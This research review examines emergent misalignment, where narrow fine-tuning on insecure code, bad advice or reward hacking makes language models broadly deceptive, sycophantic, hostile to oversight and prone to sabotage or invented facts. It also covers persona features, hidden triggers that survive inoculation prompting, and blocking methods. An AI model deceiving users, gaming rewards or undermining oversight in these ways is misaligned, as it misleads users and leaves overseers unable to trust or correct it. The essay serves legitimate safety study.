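Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on real coding problems. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but both became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. GPT-4o also more often invented facts about events after its training data ended. The misalignment spread less widely than it does after training on bad advice, and the pattern makes more sense by human standards. We would expect someone who cheats on tests to mislead the examiner, but not necessarily to recommend crimes such as bank robbery.

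Anthropic's late-2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, used the kind of reinforcement learning that the company applies to its own models, and reward hacking did lead to broader misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the researchers then trained a model further on human feedback, and some of the misalignment survived in particular contexts. Wang and colleagues didn't look for contexts that trigger misalignment in this way, so their zero on the main test is weak reassurance.

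### Why some questions are affected more than others

A misaligned model still gives good answers to many questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on three sets of 24, 320 and 1,414 questions, asking each question at least 50 times, and found large differences between questions. For example, one model's average harmlessness could be 73 out of 100 on one question and 99 on another.

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with those of the base model. The misaligned model tended to give more harmful answers to the questions that the base model also answered more harmfully, but the correlation averaged only 0.30. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions from a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. So the fine-tuning may partly undo the model's training as an assistant, as most fine-tuning seemed to do in the 24-trait study.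 This can't be the whole explanation, because different harmful datasets affected different questions.

Similarity to the training data predicts harmful answers better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

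The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported only the best-performing layer of the model. Three of the four datasets also consisted of requests for advice, which are closest to other open-ended requests, and those give a model more room to say something harmful. But the insecure code dataset showed the same pattern without this complication.

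The format of the training data also affects how misaligned the model becomes. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, for example by turning a wrong rule about blood donation into a function that returned the wrong answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The format would presumably not matter to a person who had come to enjoy giving bad medical advice.

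Even meaningless changes to a question can affect how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of the eight standard questions. A model's average harmfulness on the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on which tokens they added.

### Eight kinds of bad behaviour

Most studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, which doesn't show which dispositions have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight dispositions separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions, leaving out any on the subject of the training data. They also trained control models on good answers, using the same prompts as the harmful datasets in all but one case.

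Some behaviours are common before any harmful training, so Domingues and colleagues divide each rise by the room that was left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise in a model's deception rate from 70% to 82% covers 12 of the 30 points available, so it counts as a shift of 0.40. The same 12-point rise from 0% is a shift of only 0.12. The table shows the average shifts and how well each behaviour's shift tracks the average of all eight.

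| Behaviour | After harmful training | After good training | Correlation with overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.65 |
| Made-up or false facts | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Abusive language | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
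| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

All eight rose, and six varied closely together. Domingues and colleagues estimate that one common factor accounts for 77.5% of the variation, a second, mostly deception, for 9.8%, and a third, mostly help with weapons, for 4.1%.

However, the common factor is weaker evidence of links between behaviours than it seems. Before looking for it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each dataset, so most of what remained was differences between models. Some models barely change under any training and others change a great deal. This alone would make all eight behaviours rise together across models, even if none of them affected the others. The judges also agreed least with human raters on deception and help with weapons, the two behaviours that seemed independent of the rest, so some of that independence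 may come from errors in the judges' scores.

Models trained on different datasets misbehave in different ways. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none but raised deception by 0.31. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 in 68% of pairs. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4o, where models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

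### Refusals, ability and garbled answers

Domingues and colleagues measured whether the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, lost knowledge or begun to write nonsense, because any of these could explain a rise in harmful answers without broad misalignment. The table lists the models from most to least affected, with changes in percentage points.

| Model (release) | Average shift | Refusals | Ability | Coherent answers |
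|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B (December 2025) | 0.57 | −6.3 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.31 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 0.24 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B (March 2025) | 0.22 | +2.5 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B (March 2025) | 0.22 | +3.8 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 0.20 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 0.08 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
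| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 0.00 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Losing the habit of refusing harmful requests explains little of the broad misalignment, since both Gemma 3 models refused more often after training and still behaved worse. Wang and colleagues' experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse such requests support this. Before training on bad advice, that model already gave some harmful answers, but only in a few narrow areas. The training made it broadly misaligned, much as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. So a model can be willing to help with anything without volunteering harmful ideas.

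Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's result, but hardly explains the rest. Among the four behaviours scored against a correct answer, the correlation between lost ability and worse behaviour was no stronger than 0.27. A test that separates honesty from accuracy also supports this. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%.

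Garbled output is the most serious of the three problems. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, so for Qwen3-8B they scored a much smaller share of the answers after training than before. When they limited the comparison to questions with usable answers from both versions of a model, the shifts kept the same order. But some garbled answers are still coherent enough to be scored. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary Python functions and then asked it how to keep a neighbour off the lawn. One answer recommended a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning. The judge counted this answer as misaligned, though it looks more incoherent than malicious.

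The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues trained with LoRA, and because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, LoRA did not cover part of the processing in 48 of its 64 layers. This may explain why that model did not change. Gemma 4 changed little on average, but it shifted by 0.43 on deception, or about 12 percentage points in raw terms.

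### Is the spread coherent?

Emergent misalignment clearly passes one of the four tests of coherence, because it exceeds the shift that training would have caused regardless of its content. The average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 in the controls. The exception among the controls was Ministral trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.28 and was the only control that didn't reuse the prompts from its harmful counterpart.

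The test of direction is harder to apply. If the training had produced a hostile character, abuse and hostility to human oversight should have risen, and both did. Sycophancy should perhaps have fallen, because someone who despises people has little reason to flatter them, but it rose too. It rose when users stated their politics or suggested a wrong answer, but hardly changed when they challenged a right one with "Are you sure?" This pattern suggests that the model simply learned to give wrong answers, which would lead it to accept wrong suggestions without any wish to please. The same habit would raise the scores for deception and false facts, because the judges score both by comparing answers with the truth. It wouldn't explain the rise in abuse or in hostility to oversight.

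All eight behaviours are bad, so the benchmark can't show whether harmful training also changes unrelated traits, such as a model's tidiness or taste in music. It also can't test whether behaviours that are more closely related in people shift together more, because nobody has measured how these eight go together in people. The nearest human evidence is the modest correlations of honesty and humility with traits such as narcissism, which suggest that bad traits cluster loosely in people. These correlations don't show whether changing one trait changes another, and no experiment has made people careless or dishonest in one task and then checked whether they became cruel.

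On present evidence, training a model on a narrow fault tends to give it many bad dispositions at once, in proportions that depend on the training data. This effect is broader than we would expect in a person. A programmer who hides flaws in his code may well lie about it, but we wouldn't predict that he wants machines to enslave humanity. Models that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks came closest to what we would expect from a person, with more deception and sabotage but no general malice. Some training doesn't make models malicious at all, since the models that Chua and colleagues trained to claim consciousness still cooperated on tasks.

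The sensitivity to format and random tokens is also evidence against a lasting change of character. Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. Harmfulness declined with distance from the training data in all four trained models, but showed no consistent pattern when the models were only prompted. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach something more closely tied to the training data than a role would be, although its effects extend far beyond the original task.

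### Does narrow good training spread?

Training on one virtue might improve a model in many ways, just as training on one fault can make it worse in many ways. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed at about zero after training on correct advice, but it was already that low before training, so it could not improve.

Domingues and colleagues' controls are a better test, because several of their models had plenty of room to improve. Before training, the eight models deceived in 40% to 70% of cases. Good training lowered this by roughly five percentage points on average, while harmful training raised it by 21. Sycophancy stayed the same, despite starting rates of up to 48%, and false facts became slightly more common. The improvement was small and mostly limited to deception, and even that may be drift. The deception questions use a system prompt to set up a scenario, and a model fine-tuned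 on plain questions and answers might pay less attention to it.

Training on good examples has much broader effects when a model is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the original fault had partly survived. Dubiński and colleagues also found that some misalignment remained after they trained a model on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for a Python string, about ten times as often as without that request.

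This recovery doesn't show that one good habit leads to others, because the model was well behaved before it was trained on insecure code, and a little ordinary training may just have returned it to that state. The 24-trait study, which trained ordinary models on admirable traits, found harmful side effects as well as good ones. A fairer test would start with a model that is mediocre in many ways, train it on one narrow good habit, such as pointing out flaws in its own code, and measure the same eight behaviours.

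## What carries a change from one disposition to others, and can it be blocked?

Training a language model on one fault probably produces others because the model already represents different kinds of speaker, such as a reckless adviser, and strengthening one of a speaker's traits strengthens the others. Researchers can block much of this spread, but usually either the trained behaviour disappears too or the broader misalignment returns when the prompt changes.

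### Four explanations

The table sets out four explanations of why a change in one disposition spreads to others.

| Explanation | What training changes | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Which character the model plays | Harmless facts can change dispositions if they point to a particular character |
| Moral direction | A general tendency towards good or bad | Bad traits rise together, and harmless facts have no such effect |
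| Easier broad solution | Whatever fits the examples most simply | A model can learn a narrow fault, but only with extra effort |
| Surface style | Tone, vocabulary and format | Spread depends on how closely a question resembles the training text |

These explanations overlap, because taking on a familiar character may be the simplest way for a model to fit the examples, and a character has a style as well as morals. Most experiments can therefore show only that one explanation isn't enough by itself.

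*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while penalising any change in how it answers questionnaires in other roles. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, damage to this ability would not be necessary for misalignment.

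### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, gives the fullest account of the persona explanation. In their account, a language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and does this well by learning to imitate the people and fictional characters in that text. Developers then train it to play one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so characters who would have given the answer in that example become more likely.

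An invented example shows how quickly this could work. Suppose the Assistant is initially 95% likely to be careful, 4% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. The careful character would slip an unrequested security flaw into a program 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 90%. After one flawed program, their probabilities are 36%, 30% and 34%. After two, the probability of the malicious character is 83%. But if the user had asked for the flaw, all three might supply it equally often, in which case the probabilities wouldn't change. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as exact updating of this kind.

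Their theory is hard to refute. It allows the Assistant to be a mixture of characters that varies with context, so misalignment that appears only with certain prompts doesn't contradict it. They also attribute the effects of meaningless strings of text to the model imitating the Assistant badly. In the 24-trait study, however, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had different side effects. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, at least in a strong version, because a given trait should suggest the same character whichever method produces it.

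One of their own experiments suggests that assistant training spreads the Assistant's preferences to text the model writes as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant working out the odds of a dice roll, which the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such messages, the version before assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

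### Facts that imply an identity

Some of the strongest evidence against a purely moral direction comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), which includes the Hitler experiment described earlier. The paper also reports a change that is neither morally good nor bad, which *The Persona Selection Model* recounts. A model trained to use archaic names for birds could go on to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States had 38 states.

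In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator, the robot that protects people in the film *Terminator 2*. When told it was 1984, the year the original film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. If training simply moved a model towards good or bad, training on the good robot should have made it better.

Surface style could explain part of the bird result, since old words and old facts occur in the same books. It explains the Terminator result poorly, because that result depends on knowing the plots of two films. Both experiments show that a model can infer an identity from a few clues, but not that the effects of training on insecure code spread in the same way, since no film or history book links security flaws to a single well-known character.

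### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for misaligned characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, to find 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any one of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better.

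The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to text by morally questionable characters, and also to role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. In their main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their test detected no misalignment.

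Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, which could be either a style or part of a character. Different features also caused different misbehaviour, which a single moral direction would not explain. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a satire feature could produce factual errors.

Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. The features also respond to recognisable kinds of speaker in ordinary text, which is more informative, although deciding what a feature stands for takes judgement. Another sign comes from the reasoning o3-mini writes before it answers. After the researchers rewarded the model for inaccurate answers, this reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

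In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The link between giving bad advice and expressing a wish to rule the world may therefore come partly from fiction rather than from how bad traits occur together in real people.

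### A structure that exists before harmful training

Wang and colleagues chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, then tested whether it mattered.

The model first wrote answers under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed each answer back to it twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described them as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted a set of four directions, called a subspace, for each of four subject areas, including code and sports.

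The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style and for topic. The core shared by the persona subspaces overlapped with the style core by 0.18 and with the topic core by 0.10. Style is therefore a small part of what the model represents about a reckless speaker.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to be misaligned while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. If each activation had two numbers and the subspace were the first, this would turn (5, 2) into (0, 2). The table compares this with other uses of the same subspace.

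| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout training | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.7% with no removal; 27.5% after removing a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight updates during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Remove it from activations only after training | 36% less misalignment | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add it to the untouched model, with increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

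These directions therefore seem necessary for training to misalign the model, and adding them is enough to misalign it without training. At least 98% of its answers remained coherent at the strengths shown, so the effect isn't a by-product of garbled text. Removing the subspace after training left most of the misalignment in place, which suggests a trained model may express it in other ways too.

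Blocking misalignment through the weight updates may have failed because many different updates can lead to the same activations. Removing the updates that point directly along the subspace still leaves others that can change activations along it indirectly. The two experiments also differed in how much of the model they trained.

Removal also reduced the model's tendency to show the narrow fault it had been trained on, from 0.90 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so Nadaf hadn't separated the broad misalignment from it. This measure comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention might have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character.

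The experiment also can't show whether a persona or a moral direction carries the change. Nadaf built the subspace from a contrast between reckless and careful speakers, which should matter under either explanation. A sharper test would be to train a model on a morally neutral character, such as the 19th-century bird-watcher, and check whether removing this subspace leaves that change intact.

Two of Nadaf's other results fit the persona explanation less well. The first update from training on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update from insecure code did. Nadaf interprets this as a broad drift, to which bad intent adds only a small effect. And if bad examples are evidence about a character, examples from several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount from one. A mixture of four subjects did produce more misaligned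 answers than single subjects on average (26.9% against 15.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. A more sensitive measure of the mixture's extra effect changed sign depending on how Nadaf calculated it.

All of this evidence comes from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure may come from that training rather than from pretraining.

### Do similar prompts change together?

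Zhang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning changed activations on training and test prompts, without assuming that a persona was involved. They used three combinations of a Qwen model, a harmful dataset and a set of test questions. They tried to reconstruct the change for each test prompt from the main directions of change among the training prompts. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so fine-tuning had changed the activations in similar ways for both kinds of prompt.

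The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more its change resembled theirs. At one middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for random directions. It explained only 26% at the final layer, and only 25% at the middle layer when the researchers averaged over the whole prompt instead of using its last token.

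The model may simply learn a new way of answering and apply it to any prompt similar enough to the training data. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that the prompts closest to that data drew the most harmful answers. It doesn't rule out a persona, because the shared change could itself be a change of character. Zhang and colleagues ran no comparison with harmless fine-tuning here, so some of the shared change may be general drift from fine-tuning.

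### Why doesn't a model learn only the narrow fault?

A dataset that contains only bad medical answers gives a model no reason to learn to limit its bad advice to medicine. Giving bad advice only about medicine would fit the data, but so would giving bad advice without that condition. Models can learn a condition when the data give them a reason to, as they did from the recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous.

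Soligo and others tested this explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found that the broad solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training schedules also suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach. On their larger sets of questions, no schedule improved alignment by more than about four points out of 100 without making the model learn the bad advice less well.

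Ease of learning explains why bad advice spreads beyond one subject, but not why the model also becomes hostile. A model could give bad advice on every subject without being hostile. Something must already link the two, as a persona or a moral direction would.

### Asking for the fault during training

If a model learns from what its answers imply, changing the context of those answers should limit how far training on them affects other dispositions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training examples a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that prompt.

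In a simple case, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally it picked up both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. It also learned the capitals less thoroughly, so the two habits weren't perfectly separated.

They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause broad misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. Misaligned answers became much rarer for all three, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour from their training. This is the clearest case of changing one disposition with little effect on the others. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, since a prompt saying that the assistant's code often contained a subtle error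 also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned no error did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that when the prompt already makes a trait likely, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt that trait in general. To test this, they taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Training the model on Spanish with the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against speaking Spanish in general. A matching prompt about Alice, a character the model had learned to associate with capital letters, had a weaker effect.

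Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method in four settings, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. The method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted the models to learn. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also prevented it better, as we would expect from Tan and colleagues' explanation.

Inoculation works for both languages and malice, so its success isn't strong evidence that personas carry the change. The result for unpopular tastes is better evidence. These tastes harm nobody, but training a model on them causes misalignment, and telling the model that it was malicious reduced that misalignment. The model seems to have associated unpopular tastes with a bad character.

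Later tests showed that inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested the model with harmless prompts. It gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

They also inoculated models against the Hitler persona by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler when they had no system prompt, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. But when the researchers put the training prompt back, the models gave that name nearly every time. Some did so even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

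Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the prompt asked for obvious or right answers.

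### Changing activations and weights

Casademunt and others (2025) also tried to block the spread inside the model. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes chosen directions from the activations during training, much as Nadaf did. Nadaf reports that concept ablation fine-tuning cut misalignment about tenfold. But it finds the directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned version, which a developer has to produce first.

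Persona vectors are steering vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. According to Marks and colleagues, Runjin Chen and others (2025) found that training data and prompts move a model along the same vectors. Nadaf reports that penalising a model during training for moving along a vector like the one for malice failed, because the model learned other directions that produced the same trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned during the second pass through the training data.

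Steering a model in the good direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a model with 7 billion weights away from a misaligned persona during training, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Preventative steering, another of Chen and others' methods, instead adds the unwanted trait's vector during training. This resembles inoculation, because the steering supplies the trait and so reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.

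Editing the weights after training has worked no better. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models, but this didn't reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of those changes. Nadaf also tried to clear the subspace from the weights entirely, but this gave no protection, since adding the subspace back to the activations produced misalignment at the same strength as before. The GPT-4o experiments showed that retraining on good examples is more effective, though some misalignment can survive it.

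### Do people's opinions spread in the same way?

When a change in one of a person's attitudes spreads to others, researchers usually attribute it to a drive for consistency, motives that several attitudes share, or social pressure. Only shared motives have a close counterpart in the experiments on models.

Fine-tuning has no counterpart to the human drive for consistency, because it includes no step at which a model could notice a conflict between its beliefs. Training a model on insecure code does not involve eliciting its opinion of humanity or comparing that opinion with the code. When Tan and colleagues write that inoculation makes a trait "less surprising", they mean only that the model already gave the training text a higher probability, not that inoculation eased a conflict. Models can also leave plain contradictions in place, as did the model that both used and rejected a false law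 of gravity. A model that can read its own earlier answers may try to match them, which looks more like human consistency, but it may only be continuing a text.

A shared motive is a common cause. Someone who cares deeply about security may favour both strict rules and a strong army, and would presumably care less about both if that concern faded. A persona subspace would play the same part in a model, and it resembles the belief system in Coppock and Green's diagrams. Nadaf could remove this proposed common cause from a model, which no researcher can do to a person. Without it, the model learned neither the narrow fault nor the broad misalignment. Readers of the libertarian op-eds changed their minds about the target issue alone, so their persuasion didn't depend on a shared belief system. If Nadaf's result holds in other models, the two kinds of change happen differently.

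Social pressure has a partial counterpart in model training. Models can learn Converse's "packages" of opinions from what people write. But people also have friends and party leaders who object when one opinion doesn't fit with the others. No one objects to the inconsistency when a model in training gives bad medical advice but remains kind. In reinforcement learning, a judge does score the model's answers, but only on the target trait.

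Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to casting a child as a bully in a school play, where praise teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The comparison explains why it matters that someone asked for the behaviour. But inoculated models did something like bullying classmates when a teacher asks for the truth, which we wouldn't expect from the child. The word "inoculation" can also mislead, because in psychology it means showing people weakened arguments so that they can resist stronger ones later.

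## Can the human and the model results be compared on one scale?

Nobody can yet compare the human and model results directly. Spillover was about −2% of the target effect in the op-ed experiment and 27% in the 24-trait study of models, but the two teams averaged their results differently. The method behind the 27% would give roughly 10% to 25% for the op-ed readers even if none of their other opinions had moved. Questionnaires raise a separate problem, because a model's answers can reflect learned patterns in which opinions go together in people, even if its behavior doesn't.

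### Two ways of averaging

The human and model figures can't be compared directly because the two studies averaged their results differently. The human figure is the pooled estimate in *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, and the model figure is the median over 237 runs by Hunter and colleagues. Coppock and Green kept the signs when they averaged, so a rise on one issue cancels a fall on another. Hunter and colleagues averaged absolute sizes, so a rise of 3 and a fall of 3 both count as 3. This difference weakens the figures' apparent suggestion that a model's traits are tied together far more tightly than a person's opinions.

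In the invented example below, an intervention raises tradition by 10 points in each of two groups.

| Non-target value | Expected direction | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Up | +3 | +3 |
| Security | Up | +2 | −2 |
| Self-direction | Down | −2 | +2 |
| Stimulation | Down | −3 | −3 |

In both groups, the signed average is zero and the average absolute size is 2.5, or 25% of the target effect. But every value in the first group moved as the Schwartz circle predicts, while half of those in the second moved the wrong way. To capture this difference, we have to count a change as positive if it goes in the predicted direction and negative if it doesn't. Spillover is then 25% in the first group and 5% in the second.

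Coppock and Green's average is of this last kind. They scored every question so that a higher number meant a more libertarian answer, and all four articles favored libertarian positions. The average therefore suits a test of coherence, though it could miss incoherent movement. Hunter and colleagues' ratio detects movement of any kind but can't show whether it was coherent.

Random error alone also keeps the average absolute change above zero. If errors follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured changes in the other values would average 2.4 points in absolute size even if only the target value had moved. That is 24% of a 10-point target effect.

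With roughly 400 to 600 people per group in the op-ed experiment, the random error in a single non-target effect is about 0.06 standard deviations, so chance alone would produce an average absolute effect of about 0.05. That is 12% of the target effect for Mechanical Turk, 20% for Lucid and 23% for elites. These are rough estimates, but the last two fall within the 20% to 31% range that Hunter and colleagues found across methods and models.

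Sampling error is probably a smaller part of the model figure, because each trait score averages over many more questions. By a similar estimate, it would add at most about 0.1 units per trait, and drift adds to that. An error of 0.1 units is 5% of the target effect in a run that moved its target by 2 units, but half the effect in a run that barely met the 0.2-unit minimum for inclusion.

The closest figure to a directional one for models comes from the forecast based on human psychology. Where it predicted a sizeable change, the actual change was typically 63% as large, ignoring direction. A line fitted to the results, which accounts for direction, had a slope of only 0.45. Neither number is a share of the target effect, so they can't replace the 27%.

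The human figure also depends on the experiment used. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, signed spillover was about 28% of the target effect. With that study as the human baseline, people and models would look almost identical on this measure.

### One article against a course of training

In Coppock and Green's op-ed experiment, each participant read one article once and was free to reject it. The average included the participants who were not persuaded. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 examples of the trait. The two Qwen models went through the examples once, but Nemotron went through them three times because a single pass had no measurable effect. Reinforcement learning ran for up to 15 steps and stopped early only if the average reward stayed at or above 0.85 out of 1 for two steps in a row. Hunter and colleagues then excluded the runs that had failed to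 move their target.

Changing the weights can't explain the whole gap, because the ratio was about the same when the researchers used only a system prompt. A system prompt is text, like an op-ed, but it instructs the model to display a trait, whereas an op-ed gives readers reasons they may find weak.

The units also differ. In the op-ed experiment, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. In the 24-trait study, it measures how much individual replies differ across questions and across altered versions of one model. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations may therefore not mean the same in both.

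Finally, the human result is an average over hundreds of people, while each model result comes from one model trained once. If half the readers moved 3 points up and half moved 3 points down, the average change would be zero even though every reader had changed. Repeating a training run with other examples would show how much its side effects vary by chance, but this is closer to testing one person many times than to testing many people. To measure how individuals differ, researchers need different models. Hunter and colleagues had three, two of which were versions of the same model.

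### What a fair experiment would hold equal

A fair experiment would ask people and models the same questions and fix the expected direction of each non-target attitude in advance. It would then calculate spillover in the same way for both:

coherent spillover = average of [expected direction × (change in non-target − change in control)] ÷ (change in target − change in control)

The expected direction is +1 for attitudes that should rise with the target and −1 for those that should fall. Unrelated attitudes need a separate average, since they shouldn't move in either direction.

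The target should also move equally far in people and models, which means adjusting how much treatment each receives. Coppock and Green suggest persuading the same people repeatedly, until each has changed their mind at least once. In practice, a single language model could argue with people and with other models, following the same instructions for the same number of turns, while control groups have equally long conversations about something else. This would compare persuading people with prompting models. Comparing people with fine-tuned models would require control models given neutral training, and people whose new opinion had lasted for weeks, because the effects of fine-tuning persist.

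Whether the results are comparable depends as much on which non-target attitudes are measured as on the strength of the intervention. Coppock and Green's four issues were barely correlated, while Hunter and colleagues' list of traits includes near neighbours such as power-seeking and acquiring resources. Hunter and colleagues concede that some of what they call spillover is therefore closer to a second measurement of the target. A fair experiment would need to measure the same mixture of close, distant and opposed attitudes in humans and models.

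### Links across people and links within a person

The expected directions can come from either of two human patterns: whether people who favour one policy tend to favour another, or how one person's support for a policy changes as her support for another changes. These patterns can point in opposite directions. Suppose Ann rates spending on the police and on the army at 8 out of 10, and Ben rates both at 2. Across the two of them, higher support for one goes with higher support for the other. But Ann thinks of public money as limited, so in a month when her rating for the police rises to 9, her rating for the army falls to 7.

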